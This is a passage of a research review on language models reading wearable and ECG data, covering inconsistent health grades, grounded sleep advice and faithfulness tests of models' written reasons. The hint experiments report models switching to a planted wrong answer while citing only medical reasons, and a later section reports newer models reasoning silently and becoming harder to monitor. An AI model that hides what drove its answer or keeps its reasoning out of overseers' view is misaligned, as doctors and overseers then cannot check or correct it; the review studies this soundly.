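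SensorLM is trained to describe data, so the question of causes hardly arises. Its training set covers 59.7 million hours of recordings from more than 103,000 people, which is too much to caption by hand, so Zhang and colleagues used software to compute averages and extremes, detect rises, falls and spikes, and list logged events. The software then inserted the results into sentence templates. One caption describes an outdoor bike ride from minute 550 to minute 561, and another describes a mood the wearer logged as "Frustrated".

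This is a much safer way to produce training text than asking a language model to explain an ECG it can't read. A caption's statement that heart rate rose is based on a calculation, but the bike ride label may come from the watch's activity detector, which can be wrong. The main tests of SensorLM, which include recognising activities and matching recordings to captions, don't measure whether a sentence the model writes about a new recording is true. A researcher could test many such sentences by applying the rules that produced the training captions to the new recording. This would check whether heart rate rose, but not whether a stated reason for the rise was correct.

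### One reporter's heart, graded from F to B

In January 2026, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to people on a waiting list. The tool can read a user's Apple Watch data and medical records. Geoffrey Fowler, the *Washington Post*'s technology columnist, gave it a decade of his data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. His column also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026).

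Fowler asked ChatGPT for a simple score for his heart health and longevity, and it gave him an F. When he objected, its reply described the grade as a blunt reading based only on device data and offered a more useful one if he connected his medical records. After he connected them, the grade was a D. When he later repeated the question several times, the grades ranged from F to B. Across these conversations, ChatGPT sometimes failed to retain his age and gender, and sometimes left out his recent blood tests.

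Fowler's doctor said he did not deserve an F, and that his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for further fitness testing. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis "baseless" and the changing grades "totally unacceptable". He worried that healthy people would be frightened and unhealthy people falsely reassured.

The reasons given for the low grades partly matched Fowler's recorded data. ChatGPT relied heavily on VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, and an Apple Watch only estimates it. Apple says it has validated its fitness measures, but independent researchers have found that the estimates are 13% too low on average. Fowler's resting heart rate also shifted noticeably whenever he bought a new watch, and ChatGPT treated the shifts as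 changes in his heart. An explanation based on either figure would have matched his data but given him little information about his health.

OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the wide swings. It said ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working on making answers more stable before a wider release. When asked the same question, Anthropic's Claude gave grades that varied between a C and a B−, and Anthropic said some variation is inherent in chatbots.

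The grades can't all be right, because Fowler's heart health did not change from failing to good between conversations. A user who asked once would have received one grade with a detailed justification and no sign that another conversation might produce a different grade, so they could not have judged from the justification how firmly the data supported the grade. The question is part of the problem, because medicine has no agreed rule for turning VO2 max, blood pressure and cholesterol into a letter grade. ChatGPT could have said this instead of giving one.

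One person's test can't establish how often this happens. Fowler tried an early version, and the only standard for judging his results was the opinion of two doctors. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) contrasts his column with the very different experience of Amy Gleason, a federal health adviser whose daughter has a rare disease, but neither account shows what a typical user would get.

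A better test would ask the same question several times for each of many wearers and compare two kinds of variation:

reliability = *V*_between / (*V*_between + *V*_within)

Here *V*_between is the variance of people's average grades, and *V*_within is the variance of repeated grades for the same person. If the two are equal, reliability is 0.5, and half the variance in single grades comes from differences among repeated grades for the same person. Consistent grades can still be wrong, so the researcher would also need to know how healthy the wearers were.

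### Health assistants in late 2026

These assistants have since reached many more people. According to *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, such systems moved quickly from prototypes to consumer products between late 2025 and early 2026. ChatGPT Health came to Android in November (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*). OpenAI has had most of a year to improve it, so Fowler's grades may not describe the current version.

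Google's Health Coach has drawn complaints about factual errors. In May, Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* described an early user's report that the coach had invented workouts. In August, a reviewer for Android Authority received notifications with incorrect health data. The errors disappeared once he opened the app and it refreshed. He called this hallucination, but it sounds more like a syncing delay. If so, the model may have accurately described the data it had. The user gets a false statement either way, but a syncing fault needs a different fix from an invention.

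Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* describes an expert advisory panel, feedback from thousands of users and continuous validation. Users can't work out an error rate from that description. They can't work one out from complaints either, because people whose coach works well have little reason to write about it.

Many users would struggle to catch mistakes themselves. *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026* (Boxall, 2026) cites a poll of 2,000 British adults in which 60% had looked at wearable data and not understood it. Boxall also showed his own data to doctors, nurses and paramedics during several recent appointments, and each dismissed it as unreliable.

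### Advice traced to the wearer's record

In September, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, a controlled comparison that includes one of these assistants. They built a system whose advice a reader can trace to the wearer's data and to published guidance. They used Fitbit records from 1,500 adults, each with 14 to 60 consecutive complete days.

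The system first summarises the record, for example by comparing the last seven nights with the seven before. It then states the main pattern, picks from 22 evidence cards and writes the advice. Each card contains a reference value, an interpretation or a recommendation, with the conditions for using it and the claims it can't support. According to one card, adults generally need at least seven hours of sleep, but individual needs vary. According to another, estimates of deep and REM sleep are too uncertain to serve as personal targets.

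GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the training examples, and two checks filtered them. First, software compared the numbers with the record and the cards. Then a separate GPT-5.6 Sol agent read the finished advice and tried to identify the cards behind it without being told which they were. The researchers kept an example only if the agent's list matched the actual cards. They trained small models on the remaining examples, and the smallest model had 0.8 billion parameters.

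Five medical students first rated 90 pieces of advice from the smallest model without seeing the wearers' records. They gave an average of 4.96 out of 5 for whether the summary clearly presented all the important sleep data. They couldn't check this without the records, so the score can only mean that the summaries seemed complete.

The second round was much better. Five physicians and medical students rated advice on 30 cases while able to see each case's record. They compared three versions of the advice for each case, unlabeled and in random order. One version came from GPT Health, apparently the model behind ChatGPT Health, and another from a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on the finished advice.

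| Rating (1 to 5) | Tan and colleagues' model | GPT Health | Trained on finished advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements match the record | 4.98 | 4.08 | 4.67 |
| Reasons rest on the data | 4.88 | 4.43 | 4.28 |
| Overall quality | 4.47 | 3.80 | 3.90 |
| Readability | 4.85 | 4.28 | 5.00 |

The new model and GPT Health differed most in accuracy about the wearer's own data. GPT Health made errors even though the researchers had put the daily figures and basic statistics in the prompt. In the consumer app, missing or out-of-date data could cause more errors. The raters belonged to the research team and may have recognised their own system's style. Two additional physicians who rated five of the cases also put GPT Health last for accuracy, at 3.80 against 4.80 for the new model.

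Accurate numbers did not guarantee good advice. In a separate analysis, 99% of the numbers that GPT-5.6 Sol cited on its own, without the checks, appeared in the wearer's record. But it advised a 69-year-old woman to allow more time for sleep when she was already awake for about 70 minutes of her time in bed, mostly after first falling asleep. Her problem was interrupted sleep, so more time in bed was the wrong remedy, and checking each number would not have revealed the error.

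Tan and colleagues also removed days from the test records and measured how well the cards behind the small model's advice matched the reference cards, where 1 is a perfect match. The score fell from 0.680 with complete records to 0.601 with 10% of days missing and 0.545 with 30% missing. Some of the fall may be legitimate, because the researchers chose the reference cards using the complete records, and the best advice can change when days are missing. They also removed days at random, whereas people often stop wearing a watch when they are ill or travelling, and those nights may be unusual.

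Even with complete data, the cards leave much to the model's judgement. In two of the published examples, a 70-year-old man was awake for 61 minutes a night after first falling asleep, and a 41-year-old woman for 41 minutes, each about twice the card's limit for their age group. The small model told the man that his sleep was interrupted and suggested having any caffeine earlier, but told the woman that her recent pattern was worth maintaining. The different advice is arguably justified, because she slept about eight hours and her time awake had fallen from 65 minutes. The relevant card allows a pattern to continue if no repeated concern "outweighs" it, but does not say how to weigh them. A sleep specialist could therefore trace every number in the advice and still reasonably disagree with it.

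## Do a model's written reasons show how it reached its answer?

Software can compare every number in a piece of sleep advice with the wearer's record, and a cardiologist can check an ECG for the missing P waves cited in an explanation. Neither check shows whether those findings produced the answer, because a model can cite real findings while basing its answer on something it never mentions.

Developers of commercial models usually let outsiders see only the text the models produce, so researchers rely on perturbation tests, in which they change the input and compare the model's reasons as well as its answers before and after.

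### What researchers change

Researchers can delete a reasoning step, such as the model's sentence about missing P waves, to test whether the model uses what it wrote. They can also test whether it uses the underlying fact by deleting that fact from the input. The results can differ because a model may get the fact directly from the input and not need the sentence later.

In multiple-choice tests, researchers can also reorder the answer options. The order has no medical meaning, so if the model keeps choosing option B wherever the right answer is, an explanation that cites only symptoms leaves out the real cause of its choice.

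The clearest test of a model's written reasons is to plant a hint. Researchers add a line to the prompt that favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation has to mention it. Researchers can do the same with X-rays and other images, for example by adding a misleading mark.

### A planted "possible AFib" alert

Many ECG files have a text field for the device's own reading. Suppose a researcher takes 100 single-lead watch recordings that cardiologists agree are normal and gives each to a model twice, once with the field empty and once with "possible AFib" in it. The model reports atrial fibrillation in 4 recordings when the field is empty, and in those 4 plus 36 others when the field contains the alert.

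The recordings were identical both times, so the alert caused the 36 switches, apart from any that reflect ordinary variation between runs. (Running the empty version a second time would show how many to expect.) The explanation mentions the alert in 9 of the 36 cases (25%). The other 27 explanations cite irregular RR intervals and missing P waves. The percentage excludes the 60 recordings that the model still called normal, because the alert didn't change those answers.

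A cardiologist who looked at the 27 traces would reject the explanations because the findings they describe aren't there. Copying is much harder to notice when the patient really has atrial fibrillation, because the recording then shows the textbook findings.

A model can reasonably use an alert as evidence, but a doctor may then count that evidence twice. Suppose 2% of similar wearers have atrial fibrillation, and the alert is 20 times as likely to appear for someone who has it as for someone who doesn't. The alert then raises the probability from 2% to about 29%. If the model reads the trace independently and its reading is equally informative, its agreement raises the probability to about 89%. If the model only copied the alert, the probability is still 29%. The doctor can't tell from a confident paragraph about P waves whether the model read the trace or copied the alert.

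### Three commercial models on exam questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran tests of this kind on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 text-only multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

In the removal test, each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only 10% to 12% of the removals changed the answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the answer often doesn't depend on the stated steps.

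A model may give the same answer after a clue is removed because the remaining clues are enough, as an example from Afolabi and colleagues suggests. A baby boy with Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited immune disorder, has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and microbes inside large bubbles in his white blood cells. When the researchers blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still said that bacterial infections had put him in hospital several times. The silver hair also fits only one of the five answer options, so a model that used all the clues would still choose the same one. The researchers acknowledge that removing single steps gives a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

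They also report that removals corrected wrong answers more often than they spoiled right ones, and this claim is misleading.

| Model | Right before removal | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 9% | 22% |

This test is weak evidence that the reasons were unfaithful. Removing the cited clues lowered accuracy in all three models, as one would expect if the clues mattered. ChatGPT started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The removals made 5% of the right answers wrong (about 4.6) and 31% of the wrong answers right (about 2.5), a net loss of about 2 points, which matches the measured fall from 92% to 90%. The same arithmetic gives a loss of about 6 points for Gemini and 7 or 8 for Claude. (Claude's loss is given as 1 point in the paper's text and 8 in its table,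 so the table is probably right.) The correction rates are also based on only 8 to 14 questions per model.

In the position test, three worked examples came before each question, and option B was correct in all of them. When the correct answer to the real question was a different option, the models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned position, but position had almost no effect on the answers. Earlier studies found that position did influence models. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust or that these questions were comparatively easy. Three examples may also be too few to bias the models toward B.

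The hint test produced the strong result. In this test, the researchers added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to each question. The table shows what happened when the hint was wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted answer | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
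| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Most of these wrong answers came from the hint, so an explanation that gives only medical reasons for them is unfaithful. ChatGPT and Gemini gave only such explanations. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, but it followed the hint in 80% of cases whether or not it mentioned it. The mention still lets a reader see where the answer came from and discount it. When the hint was right, Claude never mentioned it, although 11 of its 100 answers differed from its answers without a hint.

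The software may have missed some acknowledgements because it looked for phrases containing the word "hint", which would exclude "the answer provided is B". The models also had only two to four sentences for their reasoning. A line that states the correct answer is closer to an instruction than a device's "possible AFib" is, so a model might follow an alert much less often. These percentages therefore can't replace a test with alerts. Afolabi and colleagues call for tests with ambiguous hints and contradictory vital signs.

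### What doctors and lay readers noticed

Afolabi and colleagues also had the models answer 30 health questions posted on Reddit. Five physicians and ten lay readers rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

The physicians' ratings for medical accuracy differed clearly between models, at 4.03 for ChatGPT, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. The lay readers' trust scores were nearly level, at 3.98, 3.91 and 3.83. Lay readers tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but the correlation was only 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. They also tended to find ChatGPT's more accurate answers harder to understand (−0.37). These correlations are rough because there were only 30 answers per model, but they give little reason to treat a patient's trust as a sign of accuracy.

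The physicians' ratings measure quality and plausibility. They can't measure faithfulness, although the paper describes them that way, because the physicians judged qualities such as logic, completeness and potential harm from the text and couldn't see how the models had produced it. The models were also prompted for concise answers and weren't asked to explain them.

### Subtler hints and edited X-rays

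Ji, Guo and colleagues, in *MedOmni-45°*, tried a wider range of hints on 1,804 medical questions. The seven kinds of hint included a user's suggestion, a highlighted option, an appeal to clinical guidelines and a reminder of the model's own earlier answer. Each kind had two versions that favoured different options. Seven models produced about 189,000 responses. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and people checked a sample of its judgements. The newest models tested dated from the first half of 2025.

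When a hint changed the answer, GPT-4o acknowledged the hint only 20% to 30% of the time. QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, did so up to 84% of the time, so failing to acknowledge hints is avoidable. OpenAI's o4-mini-high often gave no written reasoning and was excluded from this measure.

Acknowledgement also depended on the kind of hint, averaging below 10% when the hint was part of structured background information or referred to the model's earlier answer. A device alert in a file's text field is a worrying case because it resembles structured background information. Ji and colleagues also report that more accurate models tended to have lower safety scores, which combine resisting hints with acknowledging them. But that correlation (−0.53) comes from seven models, too few to establish a trade-off.

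Interpreting chest X-rays is closer to interpreting ECGs than text-only tasks are, because the model has to interpret something other than text. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) altered both the images and the accompanying text for six models. Proprietary models scored 25.0% on causal attribution and open models scored 1.4%, although some open models matched the proprietary ones in accuracy. The gap was much smaller on clinical fidelity (36.1% against 31.7%).

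These scores came from an automated evaluator, which Moll and colleagues compared with four human readers. Agreement was strong for attribution (Kendall's tau of 0.67), moderate for fidelity (0.39) and close to zero for whether the tone of confidence was appropriate (0.09). The attribution result is therefore the most dependable, and even the better group did badly on attribution.

They also found that text cues shifted explanations more than visual cues did. If ECG models behave the same way, a short text alert could influence an explanation more than the trace does. Explanations that acknowledged a planted cue weren't always grounded in the image, so a reader can't assume the rest of an explanation is faithful just because it mentions the cue.

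### Tests on physiological signals

These experiments all used text questions or X-rays, and their percentages may not apply to heart or sleep recordings. The closest tests on signals change the recording itself, as Oh and colleagues did when they withheld or swapped ECGs. In *ECG-LLM* (2026), a model given no ECG returned a request for the missing trace instead of a diagnosis. When random noise replaced the ECG, the model's text lost clinical coherence. The developers infer that meaningful predictions depend on the structure of the ECG.

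That is probably right, but it says little about the written reasons. Suppose a model detects atrial fibrillation from the RR intervals alone and adds "missing P waves" because that phrase usually appears with "atrial fibrillation" in its training text. The model would behave the same way in both tests. The method in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* would not expose this either, since it checks whether a cited finding is present and relevant, not whether the finding led to the answer. *CARE-ECG* (2026), which presents a system for answering "what if" questions about ECGs, says it remains difficult to determine which physiological factors drive such models' predictions.

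A researcher could find out by varying the two findings separately.

| RR intervals | P waves | Answer if the model uses only intervals | Answer if the model uses only P waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Missing | Atrial fibrillation | Atrial fibrillation |
| Irregular | Present | Atrial fibrillation | Something else |
| Regular | Missing | Something else | Atrial fibrillation |
| Regular | Present | Something else | Something else |

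The middle two rows distinguish between the explanations. Both combinations occur in real patients, so the test wouldn't need artificial signals. A healthy young person's heart can beat irregularly with every P wave present, and a rhythm that starts near the junction between the atria and ventricles can be regular with no visible P waves. If a model cites missing P waves in the first row but still answers "atrial fibrillation" in the second, their absence wasn't necessary for its answer. The researcher could then add the alert to all four rows and measure how much it changes the answer.

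### How much does an unfaithful explanation matter?

A step can fail a removal test and still be a true part of the explanation, because another finding may be enough to support the same answer. The hint test doesn't have this weakness, because the researcher knows what changed the answer.

There is also good evidence that written reasoning affects a model's answer. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave 95 models 87 tasks based on real clinical text and asked for the answer either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, 82 of the 95 models had lower average scores, and GPT-4o lost 3.5 points. If the answers had been fixed beforehand, writing out the steps should have made little difference. However, the steps can influence an answer and still leave out other things that influenced it.

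Another objection is that a justification written afterwards can be medically correct. A cardiologist may recognise atrial fibrillation at a glance and only then list the criteria, and the list is just as useful. This objection seems right for a doctor who has the trace and the time to read it. She needs to know whether the findings are in the trace and whether they support the diagnosis, and she can judge both without knowing how the model works.

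Faithfulness matters more to people who can't check every trace. A clinic that receives thousands of watch recordings, for example, wants to know when the model will fail. If the model copies alerts, it will be wrong when they are wrong, and explanations that cite P waves will hide this dependence until someone tests for it.

Doctors rationalise too, and their stated reasons may leave out things that influenced them, such as a colleague's remark or the reading printed at the top of the page. It would be unfair to demand complete reasons from a model when no doctor gives them, but this is a better argument for checking a model's reasons than for trusting them. A hospital can get an independent opinion by asking a second cardiologist who hasn't seen the alert. Running the same model again on the same file doesn't provide one, and a hidden shortcut in the model can affect every patient whose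 recording it interprets.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Written steps are most likely to be faithful when the model can't solve the problem without them. By late 2026, the newest models could do much more without writing anything. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

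AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

The developers report the same trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor it through its written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that unwritten reasoning improves as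 models get better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some design changes. If so, the trend will probably continue as models improve.

None of this work concerns ECGs, and a model that can reason silently may not have done so in a given case. But a cardiologist needs only seconds to recognise many rhythms. If a new model can perceive the trace well enough, it could plausibly reach the diagnosis before it writes anything, and its reasons would then be a summary written afterwards. The models in the hint experiments are all older than GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2, so we don't know whether the newer ones acknowledge hints more or less often.

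Researchers can also look for evidence of how a model reached its answer in its internal activity. One tool, the Jacobian lens, translates the vectors in a model's middle layers into words. A Jacobian measures how much each output number changes when each internal number changes slightly. Researchers average Jacobians over many positions in text to get a fixed conversion for each layer, which shows the concepts that the model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar internal states and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate concepts that a model used in its reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

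In the planted-alert experiment, such a tool might show "fibrillation" in the middle layers as soon as the model has processed the alert, before it reaches the ECG. That would be a useful clue but not proof, because a model can represent a concept without using it. The researcher would have to suppress the concept and see whether the answer changed. There may be no convenient word for the shape of a P wave, and a lens fitted to ordinary text may not work on the vectors an ECG encoder supplies. Lindsey argues that as models do more reasoning without writing it down, it becomes more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly.

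LEAP-LLM's developers replaced the tokens for chosen leads inside an ECG language model and measured the effect on its answer. They did not test the model's written reasons, but the same method could. If the model writes that it found ST elevation in leads II, III and aVF, replacing those leads' tokens should weaken its diagnosis more than replacing others would. That result would support the part of the explanation that names the leads, but not the claim that it found ST elevation there.

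These methods need access to the model's internal values, which a hospital doesn't have when it uses a commercial model through the normal interface. The hospital can still attach false alerts to normal recordings and count how often the diagnosis changes.

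## Can models be built so that their reasons can be checked?

Testing a model with false alerts shows how often it copies them, but not whether to believe its explanation for the next patient. Judging that explanation requires the model to link each reason to its evidence. Some designs link a reason to a measurement from the patient's own recording. Others link it to a textbook or to whatever a different model ranked as important, which is much less useful for checking the reason.

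### Following "QRS duration is prolonged"

Suppose a model reads a 12-lead hospital ECG and writes "QRS duration is prolonged". In a checkable design, the system records every step that leads to this statement. The values in this example are invented.

| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| Measurement | In lead V1, the fourth QRS complex runs from 3.212 to 3.348 seconds and lasts 136 milliseconds. The median of all beats is 134. |
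| Threshold | More than 120 milliseconds counts as prolonged, with a page reference. |
| Finding | 134 is more than 120, so the QRS duration is prolonged. |
| Conclusion | V1 also shows a second upward peak (an rSR′ pattern), so the patient has right bundle branch block. |

Parts of this design already exist. Agents such as PHIA compute the numbers they cite. *CAMEL* (2026) describes an ECG language model trained on about 30 million questions and answers generated from software measurements, some of them about the QRS duration of a single numbered beat. *Failures Reveal What Metrics Miss* (2026) describes an agent that improves ECG classifiers, in which every measurement function must include a page or section reference and a short description of its rule. *ATRIA* (2026) presents a system that stores its intermediate results, so a doctor can ask for the evidence behind a sentence in an ECG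 report. The paper illustrates this with four cases, which can't show how often the evidence is right.

A record like this lets a reader catch misquoted numbers, wrong thresholds and conclusions that don't follow. One example published in *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains such an error. The model writes that the QRS duration is "prolonged at 120 ms" and concludes that the patient has right bundle branch block. But the rule behind its training text counts 100 to 120 milliseconds as intermediate, a sign of incomplete block, and only longer durations as wide. The patient's original report also says right bundle branch block, so the error may be in the number rather than the conclusion. GEM, an earlier model, gives durations of up to 150 milliseconds for the same recording. Start and end times for the QRS complex would let a reader determine which figure is correct.

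Automated checks can miss errors in the measurements they rely on. If the software places the end of the QRS complex 30 milliseconds too late, a normal complex of 106 milliseconds is measured as 136. Code that uses the same boundaries, as the checks in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* do, will confirm the false finding that the complex is wide. A cardiologist who looks at the marked beat may detect the error, as may a second segmentation program.

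Checking a statement against an average can also be misleading. If normal beats with a QRS duration of 95 milliseconds alternate with early beats from the ventricles of 155 milliseconds, the mean is 125 milliseconds. The statement "QRS duration is prolonged" then passes the check, although conduction is normal in every other beat.

The record also doesn't show what the model left out. If the same ECG has ST elevation and the model never mentions it, every statement in the explanation can pass the check even though the patient is having a heart attack.

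Even when the recorded values are correct, the model may not have used them to reach its conclusion. *ECG-LLM* reports that its model identified complete bundle branch block in 93% to 100% of cases, while its accuracy on questions about interval ranges varied from 62% to 100%. The model may therefore recognise the block from its overall shape rather than from a measured duration. The simplest way to guarantee that the conclusion depends on the recorded values is to compute it from them with a fixed rule, but that rule can use only what someone thought to measure.

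### ECG-R1: a checklist and a reward for evidence

A fixed checklist is an obvious protection against omissions. ECG-R1, which has a language model of 8 billion parameters, takes a hospital ECG as both a signal and a picture. Before answering, it writes six steps that cover rhythm, conduction, enlarged heart chambers, poor blood supply, the QT interval and the overall reasoning. (The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave.)

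To create training examples, Jin and colleagues used software to measure each beat in each lead. DeepSeek-V3.1 then wrote 30,000 explanations from the measurements, using thresholds from a textbook chapter on reading ECGs. The measurements are a better starting point than a diagnosis alone, but DeepSeek was given the diagnosis too. The prompt includes the patient's original report, with instructions to use it "as an answer key" and not to mention the report or the lack of an ECG image. The listed measurements include the height and duration of the QRS complex but apparently not the rSR′ pattern, so DeepSeek could still add that pattern to an explanation from textbook knowledge.

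The new explanations still helped. When Jin and colleagues trained the same model on them instead of an older set of explanations for the same ECGs, diagnostic accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3%, and the score for citing ECG features rose from 66.2 to 79.9 out of 100.

They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for citing evidence. DeepSeek extracted up to three key phrases from each step of the reference explanation, and the model's reward was the average share of them that it reproduced:

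*R* = (1/6) Σ_k (key phrases matched in step *k* / key phrases in step *k*)

If the reference has three key phrases in the conduction step and the model writes two of them, it scores 2/3 for that step. Adding this reward to reinforcement learning raised the score for lead evidence from 4.72 to 5.81 but barely changed diagnostic accuracy (79.96% to 80.29%). However, the formula only compares the model's text with the reference text, so if DeepSeek invented an rSR′ pattern, the model gets credit for repeating it. This part of the reward also has no penalty for adding other false findings.

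The third measure was to remove either the signal or the picture at random from half of the training examples. When the model then received only the signal, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 77.9%, compared with a fall from 82.0% to 36.8% without this training. The model trained without removals had either relied heavily on the picture or been unable to cope with a missing input. The removals also made explanations from the signal alone more similar to those from the picture alone, raising their word-overlap score from 0.54 to 0.69. But agreement between two explanations is weak evidence that either is true, especially when both use stock sentences. Three of the four published explanations open with the same sentence about good technical quality.

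Jin and colleagues also compared ECG-R1 with other models on 2,381 ECGs. DeepSeek scored the answers, and a second language model, GLM-5, scored them again. The lead-evidence columns show points for correct, relevant findings in particular leads.

| Model | Accuracy (DeepSeek) | Accuracy (GLM-5) | Lead evidence (DeepSeek) | Lead evidence (GLM-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.4% | 14.5% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
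| GPT-5.1 Instant | 31.5% | 31.8% | 1.92 | 1.64 |
| MedGemma 27B | 25.2% | 29.2% | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| PULSE | 66.1% | 70.7% | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| GEM | 74.7% | 79.0% | 4.41 | 4.87 |
| ECG-R1 | 80.3% | 83.3% | 5.81 | 4.66 |

The researchers conclude that severe hallucination is widespread and that the public should not trust these outputs without independent verification. The general models' low accuracy justifies the warning, but the table doesn't include a hallucination rate. The judges compared each answer with a reference text, without access to the ECG. They gave no points for either a missing lead or an invented finding, so the scores don't distinguish omissions from hallucinations. PULSE scored almost nothing for lead evidence, yet cardiologists rated its factual accuracy slightly above GEM's (3.97 against 3.89 out of 5), probably because its short answers contained fewer errors.

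DeepSeek's scores for ECG-R1 should also be discounted somewhat, because DeepSeek wrote much of ECG-R1's training text. When GLM-5 was the judge instead, GEM scored higher than ECG-R1 on lead evidence, but ECG-R1 still scored higher on accuracy. Four cardiologists who rated answers to 100 cases gave ECG-R1 4.34 for factual accuracy, the highest of the four models they rated. However, ECG-R1 completed only about 6% of the reasoning chains in Oh and colleagues' exam.

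One published case shows how such a fluent explanation can fail. The original report lists a prolonged QT interval, which can precede dangerous rhythms. At the QT step of its checklist, ECG-R1 gave a corrected interval of about 440 milliseconds and ruled out significant prolongation. It gave the same figure for another patient. GEM misread much of this recording but did report a prolonged interval. Jin and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that ECG-R1 still has difficulty estimating QT. The checklist made the model address the QT interval, but the answer was falsely reassuring, which may be worse than leaving it out.

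### CARE-ECG: what would change the diagnosis?

The system in *CARE-ECG* puts a separate calculation between the hospital ECG and the text. An encoder compresses the recording into numbers called latent factors, and the system assigns each one a level, such as low, middle or high. A Bayesian network, a graph that stores how the probability of each item depends on others, then computes the probability of each diagnosis from these levels.

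The network can answer a "what if" question by searching for the smallest change that produces a different diagnosis:

Δ* = the smallest Δ for which the most probable diagnosis, given *e* with the changes Δ, is *y**

Here *e* is the patient's set of factor levels and *y** is the alternative diagnosis. In practice the system changes one factor at a time. Suppose the network gives infarction a probability of 0.60, which falls to 0.30 when factor 7 moves from high to middle. This accurately describes the network's behavior, because the network computed both probabilities.

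An explanation based on these factors may not describe the heart. The developers acknowledge that a factor may not correspond to the QRS, PR or QT interval and may mix the shape of the wave with noise or the placement of electrodes. They describe the counterfactuals as sensitivity analyses of the model and warn that links in the network may not be causal. The levels also depend on the other patients in the dataset. If the levels divide patients into three equal groups, then for each factor a third of the patients used to set them are "high", even if none has a QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds.

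A language model writes the final explanation from the most influential factors and passages retrieved from guidelines and textbooks. It marks its claims with tags such as "[Fact 1]". A reader can follow a tag to a medical rule but not to a beat in the recording, so the tag might support the 120-millisecond threshold but not the claim that this patient exceeds it.

With GPT-4 as the writer, the system answered 84% of questions correctly on an expert ECG benchmark, compared with 76% for the next-best system. Its reported hallucination rate was 0.05, against 0.10. The paper defines its hallucination score as

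1 − (retrieved facts that the explanation repeats / retrieved facts)

By this formula, an explanation that repeats all the retrieved facts and adds an invented ST elevation scores a perfect 0, while one that uses only the relevant fact out of four retrieved scores 0.75. If the reported rates come from the same formula, they measure how fully the text uses the retrieved passages.

As a safeguard, when the score exceeds 0.5, the system prompts GPT-4 to rewrite the explanation from the retrieved facts alone, without the patient's factors. The new explanation could be as generic as the guide-based ECG reports that Vuong and colleagues produced. The developers plan to tie some factors to measured intervals and to check explanations against the waveform, which would address the main weaknesses. None of their tests so far measures whether the answers to "what if" questions are right.

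### TRACE-TS: citing another model's evidence

*TRACE-TS* (Rastogi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to teach a small language model to explain movement data from phones and body-worn sensors. The task is to recognise activities such as walking or opening a drawer, so the results don't concern diagnosis.

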